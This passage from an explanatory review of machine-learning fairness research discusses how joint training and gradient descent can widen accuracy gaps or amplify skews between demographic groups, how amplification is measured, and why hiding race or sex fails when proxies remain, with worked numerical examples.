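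The joint model was least accurate on faces that the annotators had labelled as black. Compared with what the separate models implied, joint training widened the accuracy gap between this group and every other group except white-annotated faces. It narrowed the gap between white-annotated faces and every other group, including black-annotated faces.

The second case used Dollar Street, a collection of 23,724 photographs of people and everyday objects in homes around the world. The model had to sort each picture into one of 138 categories, and the groups were quartiles of household income. Joint training increased the poorest quartile's disadvantage relative to each of the other three, but it slightly narrowed the gaps between the richest quartile and the two middle ones.

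The Dollar Street data were less balanced than the faces. Each income quartile had the same number of pictures, but some objects had too few pictures to balance the labels across quartiles as well, so income and label could still have been associated. The model also relied on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has few pictures from many regions. Bell and Sagun accept that this may explain why poorer homes were harder to classify, but argue that it cannot explain the amplification, because the separate and joint models started from the same features.

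Dataset size also complicates both comparisons, because the joint model trains on about seven times as much data as a separate model for the faces and four times as much for the homes. If photographs from other groups help an easy group more than a hard one, the gap will grow even though the joint model has not traded one group's accuracy for another's. In the CIFAR-100 task, the separate models had higher average accuracy despite having less data, and Bell and Sagun take this as a sign that dataset size was not responsible. A more direct check would be to train the joint model on a smaller sample from each group, so that it used the same total amount of data as a separate model.

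### When should a joint model widen the gap?

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, calculate the effect for a model simple enough to analyze mathematically. Sagun is also a co-author, so the theory extends the earlier work and is not an independent check on it. Each person in group s has a list of features, x, and a label

y = w_s · x + noise

where w_s holds the true weights for that group. Groups may differ in their weights, in how widely their features vary and in how noisy their labels are. The model is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimize

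average of (y − w · x)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term is a regularization penalty that keeps the weights small. To study model size, the researchers also give the model only a chosen number of random mixtures of the features, which makes it a very simplified neural network.

Three quantities correspond to those in the earlier experiments but use prediction error instead of accuracy. The expected difficulty disparity (EDD) is the difference between the groups' errors when each group has its own model. The observed difficulty disparity (ODD) is the difference when both groups share one model. Their ratio, ODD/EDD, is the amplification of difficulty disparity (ADD), which plays the role of k.

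The theory predicts that a model can amplify the gap between groups (an ADD above 1) even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no spurious correlations. Whether this happens depends on the relative numbers of parameters, features and training examples. When there are more features than examples, amplification peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of examples, and larger models still amplify the gap. Amplification is especially strong in large models when the number of features is close to the number of examples.

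The peak occurs because a model with as many parameters as examples can only just fit every noisy label exactly, usually by using extreme weights that work badly on new cases. Each separate model has half the examples, so it reaches this point at half the size. At that size, the separate models' errors and the gap between them are unusually large, so the joint model seems to narrow the gap. ADD therefore partly measures the difference in the amount of training data, the same problem that affects the experiments.

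Regularization and training time also affect the gap between groups. With a strong penalty or very short training, ADD is close to 1. As the penalty weakens or training continues, models with more parameters than examples amplify the gap, while those with fewer narrow it. When the numbers of parameters and examples are nearly equal, the gap can first shrink and then grow. The ResNet-18 result conflicts with this pattern. That network has far more parameters than CIFAR-100 has images, but its amplification peaked early and then declined. The theory uses a simplified linear network and treats longer training as a weaker penalty, setting λ to 1/t for training time t. Either simplification could explain the disagreement, so neither result supports a general rule about when to stop training.

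### A larger gap without a loser

The role of label noise shows why the ratio alone can mislead. Subramonian and colleagues work out an idealized case with equal groups and no penalty, in which group A's information is concentrated in fewer features than group B's. If c is the noise in B's labels divided by the noise in A's, then

ADD = c / |c − 1|

The illustration below applies their result to three values of c, with A's error under its own model set to 1.

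| Noise ratio c | Errors of separate models (A, B) | EDD | Errors of joint model (A, B) | ODD | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1.1 | 1, 1.1 | 0.1 | 0, 1.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 2 | 0, 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

B's error is the same in the shared and separate models, so the gap changes because A's error disappears in the shared model. B's features vary so much more than A's that B's records determine the shared weights precisely enough for A. ADD reaches 11 because the separate models were almost equally good, which makes the denominator tiny. The absolute gap is larger in the last row, where ADD is only 1.5.

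So a high ratio can mean that the harder group lost accuracy, as it did in the CIFAR-100 task, or that the easier group gained some. To tell which happened, an auditor needs each group's accuracy under both arrangements. Giving each group its own model would help the harder group in the first case but neither group in the second.

In another experiment, training one model on both groups helped the worse-off group. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and trained a network to sort them into low and high numbers. They gave the wrong label to 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. A model trained only on green digits did noticeably worse than one trained only on red digits. The joint model performed about equally well on both, because the rule was the same for each colour and the cleaner red labels helped it learn the green digits.

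### When one group varies more than the other

*Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2025) represents the two groups as clouds of points. Each cloud has a centre, a spread (its variance) and a linear rule that labels its points. A linear classifier learns from points in both clouds, but its input doesn't include which cloud a point came from. The researchers calculate its accuracy with a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and check the results against simulations.

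When the two groups' clouds of data points had the same spread and each group supplied half the examples, the classifier was equally accurate on both, even if their labelling rules differed. Widening one cloud created an accuracy gap, even with the same 50/50 split. A group with a narrow cloud could have the higher accuracy while supplying only 10% of the examples, because a narrow cloud takes fewer points to describe.

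The researchers compare this with drug trials, which long included too few women. One justification was that women's responses vary more, for instance because of hormonal changes, and would complicate the analysis. In the model, greater variability is a reason for women to make up more than half of the participants, since the same number of people gives a less complete picture of a more varied group.

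But a wider spread does not always put a group at a disadvantage. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, use nearly the same data model and follow a linear classifier through training with squared error. When both clouds have the same centre and similar labelling rules, the classifier learns the wider one first. The initial speeds differ roughly by the square root of the ratio of variances, so a group with four times the variance starts out learning about twice as fast. With small training steps, the classifier ends up favouring the group for which

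share of the examples × √variance

is larger. In that example, the narrower group would need two thirds of the data to draw level. Points far from the centre have larger feature values, so each one moves the weights further.

Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs, where average brightness took the place of variance. They trained a small network on two groups of image classes, and the darker group needed more than half the examples to reach the same loss as the other. They also found that if the clouds have different centres and uneven labels, the favoured group can change during training and then change back, so which group is worse off depends partly on when training stops.

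The group that does worse differs between the two models, but in both, unequal variance can produce a gap when the groups are the same size. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) also analyze how gradient descent can neglect a group's features, but they assume that the groups differ in size as well as variance, so their results are less relevant to balanced data.

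### Difficulty in the photograph or the label

A model may also be less accurate for one group because that group's records contain less information. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) examines systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person, which are less accurate for women. Women's hairstyles hid more of the face than men's did, and the gap largely disappeared when the researchers chose test images in which the face filled a similar part of the picture for both sexes. Training a system on equal numbers of men and women brought no consistent improvement, because more training pictures of women do not reveal what hair covers in the test image.

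Lighting may matter in the same way. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) investigates whether differences in facial brightness contribute to the accuracy gap between African American and Caucasian women, and notes that balancing the training data does not appear to be effective at closing such gaps. These studies concern recognizing people, not estimating their ages, so they do not directly explain the FairFace result, but they show that a model can be less accurate for a group because of how the photographs were taken.

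Annotation is another possible source. FairFace's age labels record the majority opinion of three crowdworkers, not the person's actual age. If the annotators judged ages less consistently for some groups, any model tested against the labels would seem less accurate for those groups. Bell and Sagun also criticize the race labels, because the FairFace paper does not report whether the annotators had training or reference images, or consider how the annotators' cultural background might affect their judgments.

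Poor images and inconsistent labels would mainly affect the estimated disparity, because they also make a group harder to predict for a model trained only on that group. They do not by themselves explain why a joint model would add to the gap. But they could still affect k, since the ridge regression results show that label noise can make a joint model widen or narrow a gap.

### Giving the harder group more than an equal share

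When a model trained on balanced data serves one group worse, engineers can give that group more examples than the others. Bell and Sagun restored the black-annotated photographs they had discarded to balance FairFace, which gave that group about 1.6 times as many examples as each of the others. The accuracy gap between it and every other group shrank. The gaps also shrank, but by less, when they kept the balanced data and trained on each black-annotated photograph twice as often. Repeating photographs gives the group more weight in training but adds no new faces.

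They present both methods as candidates for further study. An earlier paper on face recognition, *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), similarly found that a training set with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of three other groups produced more even accuracy than one with 25% from each of the four.

Training on balanced data can still produce more equal error rates than training on the data engineers would otherwise use. *SynthFaces* (2026) reports on a face recognition model trained on artificial faces with balanced demographics. Across five benchmarks, the largest ratio between racial groups' error rates averaged 1.097, where 1 means equal rates. For a model trained on Vec2Face, another set of artificial faces, the average was 1.531. However, the model trained on balanced data was less accurate overall. The two datasets may also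 differ in more than their demographics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

No fixed share of the data for each group would suit every system, because groups that are hard for one architecture may be easier for another. Engineers would have to train a model, measure its accuracy for each group, collect more data for the groups it serves badly and train it again. That requires group labels, which many organizations do not have or may not want to collect. A standard dataset is also less useful, since the right proportions depend on the model trained on it.

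## How does training exaggerate a small skew, or create one where there was none?

Joint training can widen a gap in accuracy between groups, and training can also strengthen the link between a group and a label. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports this second effect in a model that names the activity in a photograph and the people and objects involved. In the training pictures of cooking, the cook was a woman 67% of the time and a man 33%, a ratio of about two to one. On new pictures from the same source, the model named a man in only 16% of the scenes it identified as cooking, which raised the ratio to more than five to one.

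Across 212 activities, the skew toward the more common sex grew by 5 percentage points on average. It grew for only 46% of the activities, so the average reflects large increases in some of them. The average increase was 7.2 points for activities in which one sex already made up more than 70%.

When a model's predictions are more skewed than the data it learned from, researchers speak of bias amplification. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, define it for a label coded 0 or 1 as the expected difference between prediction and label:

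bias amplification = E[h(x) − y]

Here h(x) is the model's prediction and y is the label. The average of 0s and 1s is the share of 1s, so the formula gives the share of cases that the model puts in class 1 minus the share that belong there. If class 1 means "the cook is a woman", the cooking result is roughly 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. The measure differs from the error rate because equal numbers of mistakes in each direction cancel out.

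### When the most accurate predictor exaggerates

A model can exaggerate a skew even when everything it has learned is correct. Suppose 75% of cases belong to class 1 and the features reveal little about which ones. Class 1 is then the more likely answer for almost every case, so a model that always picks the more likely answer will choose class 1 far more than 75% of the time.

Leino and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for the Bayes-optimal predictor. They assumed that each feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both classes, and that the features are independent within each class. The predictor then puts this share of cases in class 1:

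1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −log(p/(1 − p)) / D

The true share of class 1 is p, and D is the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured in units of their spread. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

With p = 3/4 and D = 1/2, β is −2.20. The first Φ is Φ(−1.95) = 0.026, so the predictor correctly classifies only 2.6% of the cases in class 0. The second is Φ(−2.45) = 0.007, the share of class 1 that it misclassifies as class 0. The predictor therefore assigns 1 − 0.25 × 0.026 − 0.75 × 0.007, or about 0.988, of all cases to class 1. Out of 1,000 cases, 250 belong to class 0, but the predictor assigns only about 12 to it, roughly six of them correctly. Its accuracy is 75.1%, barely better than predicting class 1 every time. Because this predictor is optimal, any correction of the skew would still reduce accuracy somewhat.

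Leino and colleagues found the same pattern in real records using a simple classifier suited to such data. In a dataset on drug use, the common class made up 78% of cases, and the model over-predicted it by 12 percentage points. In a dataset of banknotes, where the classes were further apart and more equal in size, the model over-predicted the common class by 4 points.

The formula compares classes, but the same arithmetic can widen a gap between groups. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another repay their loans, that D is 1/2 within each group, and that a proxy identifies each applicant's group. The most accurate predictor approves about 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so a 20-point difference in repayment becomes a 60-point difference in approvals.

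The exaggeration arises when the model turns probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. In the example with p = 3/4, the Bayes-optimal probabilities average exactly 75%, and the skew appears only when every probability above 50% becomes a yes. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed how much this step can matter by reanalyzing Zhao and colleagues' predictions for COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. The average amplification was 4.0 points, and the model predicted a man in 75.6% of the pictures, although men appeared in 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the model predicted men about as often as they appeared, amplification fell to 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, which constrained the predictions to match the training ratios, had reduced it to 2.1.

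### A skew from balanced classes

When the two classes are equally common, β is zero and the formula gives no amplification. Leino and colleagues still produced a skew with balanced data by training on a limited number of examples.

Their artificial data had one strong feature for each class, with an average 1 higher in that class than in the other and a variance of 1. They then added many weak features, whose averages were 1 higher in class 1 but whose variance was 10, so each was little help by itself in predicting the class. The optimal weight of a feature in such data is the difference between its class averages divided by its variance, which is 1 for the strong features and 0.1 for the weak ones. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, gave the weak features more than 0.1 when it was trained by gradient descent on few examples.

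Overweighting biases the decisions because all the weak features favor class 1. Each averages 0 in class 0 and 1 in class 1, so it adds half its weight to the average score. At the optimal weight of 0.1, 256 such features add 12.8, and a constant term in the model subtracts the same amount. If training left their weights at, say, 0.15, they would add 19.2. Unless the constant term changed to subtract 19.2 as well, the model would choose class 1 too often.

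The skew increased with the number of weak features and decreased as the training set grew from 100 examples to 500 and then 1,000. Features with low variance caused no skew, and larger training sets required more variance to produce one. When the variance was high enough, the model eventually reduced the weights and the skew decreased.

To see whether the training method mattered, the researchers tried other methods on the same kind of data. Logistic regression trained with L-BFGS, an optimizer that also uses information about the curvature of the loss, still produced a skew, but it was smaller and appeared in fewer configurations. The support vector machine, another linear classifier, had little skew with its usual training method. When it was trained with stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent that updates the weights from small random samples, it had as much skew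 as logistic regression. These results are good evidence that the algorithm contributes to the skew, since the Bayes-optimal predictor for these data has none.

An employer's records could follow this pattern if CVs contained many weak signs of unsuitability and few of suitability. A model might then reject too many applicants, even though half of those in the records were suitable. The excess rejections would be unfair to a group if its members had more of the weak signs of unsuitability, such as gaps between jobs. Leino and colleagues did not measure effects on groups, so this unfairness is only a possibility.

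The researchers tested removing weak features after training as a remedy. They ranked features by how much a small change in each one altered the model's output on average, then kept the most influential features for each class and set the other weights to zero. To decide how many to keep, they searched for the numbers that left the least skew without lowering accuracy on the training data. In deep networks, they treated the outputs of the second-to-last layer as the features. One network had learned to predict whether annotators had labelled a celebrity "attractive" in CelebA, a collection of photographs. Removing features cut its skew from 7.7 points to 0.2 and raised its accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%.

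So this skew was avoidable, but the experiment does not show that an uneven number of weak features caused it. In the CelebA network, only 50.2% of the features pointed to the over-predicted class. On artificial data in which 99.9% of the features pointed one way, the same remedy reduced the skew only from 24.1 points to 23.6. A standard penalty on large weights reduced it to 5.7 points but lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 71.4%.

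### Model size, data and training time

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) varied the conditions of training one at a time. They divided the categories of an image collection into two arbitrary classes, then inverted some of the images to create two groups. A setting, ε, controlled how closely group and class went together. At ε = 0.3, for example, they inverted 20% of the images in the positive class and 80% of those in the negative class. They then measured how far the model's predictions exaggerated that difference.

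Amplification was high for networks with few layers or units, fell to a minimum as the networks grew, and then rose again. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones can detect both inversion and content, and combine them to make more confident predictions. The strength of weight decay had a similar effect. Accuracy was highest at a setting of 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052, so tuning only for accuracy would have left some avoidable bias.

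Beyond a certain point, adding training data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced less amplification, but this does not indicate a good model. The networks probably fitted chance patterns in the sample and did not learn the association well enough to exaggerate it.

Amplification was greatest early in training. Accuracy rose almost at once on images that fitted the association between group and class, and much more slowly on the others. As the network learned to use the content, amplification fell, though it rose slightly each time the researchers reduced the step size. When they swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the content defined the group, the early predictions were less skewed than the data. In another experiment they blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group. The networks dampened the bias when the group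 picture was faint and amplified it when that picture was much more visible than the class picture. Availability therefore affected whether the networks amplified or dampened the bias, as well as by how much.

The linear model that Jain and colleagues analyzed has a similar early peak. In one of their examples, two groups of equal size have the same labelling rule but different mixes of labels, and group membership alone is enough to predict the label in 90% of cases. The classifier learns to use membership at a rate proportional to v + Δ and the true rule at a rate proportional to Δ, where v measures the separation between the groups and Δ the spread within them. With v = 16 and Δ = 0.1, it learns membership 161 times as fast as the rule. Its reliance on membership then fades as it learns the rule.

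Those experiments used classifiers, but researchers have since studied generative models too. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found that changing the settings used to generate images can raise or reduce amplification without changing the trained model, much as moving a classifier's cut-off can. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares ten generative models with real-world data and reports amplification in 15–44% of the effects it measures.

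Nobody can yet predict the skew of a generator's output from the skew of its training data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a developer who wants pictures of a profession to show women at their actual rate in the workforce. Matching that rate in the training data is not enough to ensure this, and they know of no training method that would.

### Can a model amplify a bias that the data do not have?

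In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found amplification in models trained on photographs selected so that every label appeared equally often with men and with women. Hall and colleagues later found no amplification at ε = 0, where group and class were unrelated, which seems to support the view that a model can exaggerate only what is already in its data. The two results are compatible because the researchers used different measures and different kinds of data.

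Wang and colleagues measured leakage, which is how well a second classifier, the attacker, can guess a person's sex from a model's outputs. They compared this with how well an attacker could guess it from the correct labels, with enough random errors added to match the model's performance. Balancing the labels made almost no difference to the gap between the two. With balanced COCO photographs, the attacker was right 63.2% of the time from the outputs and 52.9% from the labels, a gap of about 10.4 points, compared with 9.9 without balancing. In imSitu, the collection with the cooking pictures, the gap was 21.6 points with balancing and 20.5 without.

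They attribute this to unlabelled features. Suppose children often appear in cooking pictures, and appear with women more often than with men across the whole collection. A network that uses children as a sign of cooking will predict cooking too often for women, even if equal numbers of men and women cook in the training pictures. Hall and colleagues' data had no such hidden links when ε was 0, because they inverted images at random.

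But leakage may overstate the effect on decisions, because the attacker received the model's numerical scores, whereas the labels were only yes or no. Scores can differ slightly between men and women and reveal a person's sex without changing any decisions.

Hall and colleagues' measure has the opposite weakness, because it is zero whatever the model predicts when the data associate neither group with either class. They took it from Wang and Russakovsky, who compare how often the model predicts a label for each group with how often that label occurs in the group. The sign of each difference depends on which group the data already associate with the label. Without such an association, all the differences have the same sign, and they cancel because predicting one class too often within a group means predicting the other too rarely. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, criticize measures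 of this kind for being zero on balanced data. They propose comparing how well the group predicts the model's decisions with how well it predicts the labels, then dividing the difference by the sum of the two.

A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. Cooking appears in 50 of 100 pictures of women and 50 of 100 pictures of men. The model predicts cooking in 70 of the pictures of women and 30 of the pictures of men.

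| Measure (invented example) | What it compares | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Change in class share, as defined by E[h(x) − y] | 50% of all pictures predicted as cooking, 50% labelled as cooking | 0 |
| Growth of the majority sex's share | Counts a sex only if it made up more than half the cooking pictures in the data | 0 |
| Directional measure | Changes in each sex's rates of cooking and not cooking, which cancel | 0 |
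| Leakage | Sex guessed correctly for 70% from the decisions, 50% from the labels | 20 points |
| Relative predictability | (70 − 50) / (70 + 50) | 0.17 |

The model has created a 40-point gap in selection rates, and three of the five measures do not detect it. Finding no amplification in balanced data is therefore weak evidence that there was none, unless the measure could have detected it. Difficulty amplification is different because it concerns accuracy.

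The measures also differ in which mistakes they count. Zhao and colleagues reported that men's share of the pictures with a predicted keyboard had risen from 70% to 83%. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. The increase came from predicting a man too often when the picture contained a keyboard. A system that never predicts sex cannot make this second mistake, so engineers need to know which mistake they are dealing with before they choose a remedy.

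### Why training reaches the majority first

When groups differ in size, the path that training takes can produce a temporary skew of its own. Bachoc and colleagues split the average loss into a part from the majority, L₁, and a part from the minority, L₀:

L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₀(θ)

Both parts divide by the total number of examples, so a small group contributes little to the slope that gradient descent follows. Bachoc and colleagues call a low point of L₁ alone a stereotypical predictor, because L₁ leaves out the minority's examples. A low point of the full loss L is a representative predictor. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, each stereotypical predictor has a representative one within a distance of 4τ/δ, where τ limits how steep and how curved the minority's loss can be, and δ is the least curvature of the majority's loss near its low points. The smaller or less varied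 the minority, the closer the two predictors are.

A step that lowers the full loss also lowers the majority's loss almost everywhere except close to a stereotypical predictor. The minority's examples can determine the direction only near that predictor, where the majority's loss is nearly flat. The slopes there are so shallow that each step is tiny, so training takes a long time to cover the short distance that remains.

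Bachoc and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one parameter, x. The majority's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at 0, the stereotypical predictor. The minority's loss is s(x − c)²/2, which is lowest at c. If s is 0.01, the full loss is lowest at about 0.0099c, the representative predictor. Starting from −2c with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach the stereotypical predictor and roughly 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance to the representative one.

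In this small model, however, longer training hardly helps the minority. Moving the parameter from 0 to 0.0099c lowers the minority's loss by only 2%, because a single parameter cannot suit both groups. Longer training helps when the model can fit the minority without fitting the majority much worse, as large networks often can. Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on images, first from the majority alone and then from the full dataset, 3% of which came from the minority. Reaching the representative predictor took another 469 passes through the data on average, although the parameters changed by only about 0.6%.

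They also measured the delay in ordinary training. They trained a network on census records to predict who had a high income. High-income women made up 3% of the data, so a model that classified all of them as low earners and everyone else correctly would be 97% accurate. The extra time the network took to reach 90% accuracy on these women, called the catch-up overcost, was 416% of the time it took to reach 90% overall. If overall accuracy had reached 90% after 10 passes through the data, for example, the network would have needed about 42 more passes to reach 90% on these women.

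When the researchers kept only 1% of the pictures in one of the ten classes of the image collection CIFAR-10, the overcost at the 90% threshold ranged from 145% for the largest network to 450% for the smallest. It was zero when they kept 80%. The overcost depends heavily on the threshold. For ResNet-18, it was 292% at the 90% threshold but 61% at the 99% threshold, which overall accuracy also took longer to reach. Bachoc and colleagues saw similar delays in preliminary tests with another optimizer and with boosted decision trees, which are not neural networks.

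They recommend longer training and larger networks, but warn that very large ones may pick up spurious correlations. Most of their figures show accuracy on the training data. Keeping 1% of a CIFAR-10 class leaves 50 pictures, few enough for a network to memorize, so high accuracy on those pictures does not guarantee it will recognize new ones.

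## Does hiding race or sex from a model stop it from using them?

If training can strengthen a link between a group and a label, an obvious precaution is to delete group membership from the records. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains that a system is fair under this standard if neither its data nor its decisions explicitly use demographic traits. The idea has appealed to regulators. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development once proposed to protect housing algorithms from some discrimination claims if they used neither protected attributes nor close substitutes. Xiang (2022) notes that the final rule dropped the language on algorithms.

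Deleting the attribute prevents a model from using the column for sex to lower women's scores. It is much less effective when proxies remain and using them makes the predictions more accurate.

### How weak clues add up

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe how a firm can replace an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice, because other data contain the same information. They call this redundant encoding. The best-known case is redlining, in which lenders refused to serve certain neighbourhoods because of who lived there. The information can also be spread across many features. Someone's group may be embedded "holographically" in months of online activity, even if no single visit reveals it.

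Suppose, as an invented example, that each of many yes-or-no features is true of 55% of group A and 45% of group B, and that the features are independent within each group. Guessing a person's group from one feature is right 55% of the time. Going by the majority of 101 such features is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 features it is right 99.9% of the time.

Two features can also reveal a person's group together when neither does alone. Suppose half of group A rent their home and own a car, and the other half do neither. In group B, half rent but don't own a car, and half own a car but don't rent. Half of each group rents and half owns a car, so neither fact alone helps predict the group, but the two together identify it with certainty. An engineer who checked features one at a time would keep both. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) makes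 the same argument about words in text, and adds that removing every informative combination would leave a model with nothing to learn from.

Features in real data overlap, though, so extra ones may add little. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested this on the health records of about 5.2 million US patients. They trained models to predict race from names and addresses, then added insurance, diagnoses, procedures and other details, for 1,232 features in all. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC, averaged over racial groups, rose only from 0.893 to 0.907. Models that used the other features without names and addresses never did as well.

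This is good evidence that a large dataset doesn't always reveal everyone's race, but names and addresses were already informative, and other datasets differ. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the other features predicted a protected attribute in datasets that fairness researchers often use. The AUC was 0.68 for race in employment records, 0.93 for sex in census records and 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays. A model can also treat groups differently without identifying every member, because a feature that is only somewhat more common in one group can still shift that group's average prediction.

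### Why accuracy rewards a proxy

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a model will almost inevitably use information about a forbidden trait, even when the trait is hidden from it, if the trait helps to predict the outcome and no permitted feature captures the same information more directly. This can happen without anyone intending it. Lawyers call such discrimination "rational" because the trait may be useful to an honest lender or insurer, but Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, stresses that the law still prohibits it.

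It can happen even when every label is accurate and the measurements are equally reliable for both groups. Suppose an employer wants to predict ability from a test. In this invented example, ability follows a bell curve in two groups of equal size, with an average of 60 in group A and 50 in group B. The test adds random error, and the error has the same variance as ability in both groups. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is

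prediction = group average + V/(V + E) × (test score − group average)

where V is the variance of ability within the group and E is the variance of the test error. Since V and E are equal, the fraction is 1/2. Two applicants, one from each group, both score 60. The best prediction for the member of group A is 60 + ½ × 0 = 60. For the member of group B it is 50 + ½ × 10 = 55.

When V and E are 100 and the model has neither group membership nor a substitute for it, the best prediction for both applicants is about 57.8, with an average squared error of about 55.5. A feature that fully reveals the group lowers that error to 50, so a training program that minimizes squared error will use it. The formula pulls each applicant's prediction towards their group's average because a high score is partly luck, and a larger share of the people who scored 60 in group B were lucky.

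The result is unfair to able members of group B. If the employer hires everyone with a prediction of at least 58, a member of group A needs a test score of 56 and a member of group B needs 66. Among people whose true ability is 60, the employer turns away about 34% of group A and 73% of group B. These people are equally good at the job and took equally reliable tests, but their chances differ because of how other people in their groups perform.

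Others would call the predictions accurate, and on average they are. Members of group B who score 60 have an average ability of 55, so predicting 60 for all of them would overestimate them by 5 points on average. Predicting 57.8 for everyone with that score would overestimate group B and underestimate group A. Hiding the group therefore moves the error from some people to others rather than removing it. A better test would reduce the conflict. If it had a quarter of the error variance, the fraction would rise to 0.8 and the two predictions would become 60 and 58.

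### When does a feature count as a proxy?

If any link to a protected attribute makes a feature a proxy, then many useful features are proxies. Lawyers and philosophers have looked for a narrower definition that separates features that work only as stand-ins for the attribute from features relevant to the task.

Prince and Schwarcz ask whether a feature is useful at least partly because of its link to the protected trait. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns to give African Americans better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants. If the model also had everyone's genetic results, membership would probably not improve its predictions. Membership is therefore a proxy for genes. It is probably not a proxy for race,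 even though the higher prices fall mainly on Black customers, because it would predict claims equally well in a model that already included race.

Hellman objects that this test misses the most familiar example, the postcode. A postcode predicts repayment partly because it reflects wealth and income, so it would still be useful in a model that included race. It therefore doesn't count as a proxy if a proxy has to lose all its predictive power once race is included. Prince and Schwarcz's phrase "at least in part" could include postcodes, but then someone has to decide how large that part must be.

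Other definitions also have gaps. One counts a feature as a proxy if past discrimination explains its link to the group, which covers postcodes but probably not the Facebook group. Another requires an intention to select by the protected trait. The US attorney general took that approach in a July 2025 memorandum, warning recipients of federal funds against designing or applying neutral criteria to favour or disfavour a protected group. A proxy that emerges from training without anyone intending it seems to fall outside that wording. Hellman concludes that no definition can settle the matter until people agree on why using race or sex is wrong.

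Computer scientists have tried to define proxy use by what happens inside the model. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) treats the model as a program, p, and splits it into two parts:

p = [p₁/X] p₂

The first part, p₁, computes an intermediate result, X. The second part, p₂, uses X and the other inputs to produce the decision. The model makes proxy use of a protected attribute if X is associated with that attribute and influences the decision. Suppose a lender's model combines "rents" and "moved last year" into a stability score. If that score differs between racial groups, and swapping one applicant's score for another's changes decisions, then the model uses a proxy for race. If the score never affects a decision, there is no proxy use. The definition does not determine whether the use is justified, since income could meet both conditions too.

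This approach can detect a proxy that the model builds from several harmless-looking inputs. But the related *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) acknowledges that its software would miss a large number of separate proxies that each have little influence but matter together, which is when redundant encoding is hardest to see. The method also needed new techniques before it could handle deep networks.

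### What happens when engineers remove a feature

Removing proxies can help when the labels are biased. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's favourable training cases as unfavourable in datasets that looked accurate, then tested the models on the original labels. In the census records, where other features reveal sex well, relabelling 20% of high-income women as low-income widened the gap in true positive rates (the share of favourable cases that a model recognizes) from 8 points to 21. In the employment records, where race is harder to infer, the same change left the gap at 5 points. When they removed the features most closely correlated with sex from the census records, one by one, biased labels widened the gap less.

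Strong proxies for race or sex let a model apply the pattern in the false labels to one group alone. When the proxies are weak, the advantaged group is harmed too, as in the employment records, where its true positive rate also fell. The smaller gap between the groups therefore did not mean that the disadvantaged group was unharmed.

If the labels are accurate, removal may make a model worse. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a linear model that has fewer training examples than features. In one of their examples, three core features determine the label, and a spurious feature, s, is a different mixture of the same three:

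y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ and z₃ at zero, so s is 1 and y is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, it predicts 2z₁. With s, it splits the weight evenly between z₁ and s and predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The spurious feature has supplied the correct weight for z₂, which the training data contained no information about, and the wrong sign for z₃. Removing it therefore increases the error for a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and reduces it for one whose members differ mainly in z₃. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the data, so that the label is unrelated to the spurious feature, does not guarantee that removing the feature will reduce the error. The effect of removal also depends on how the core features vary in the training data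 and in each group.

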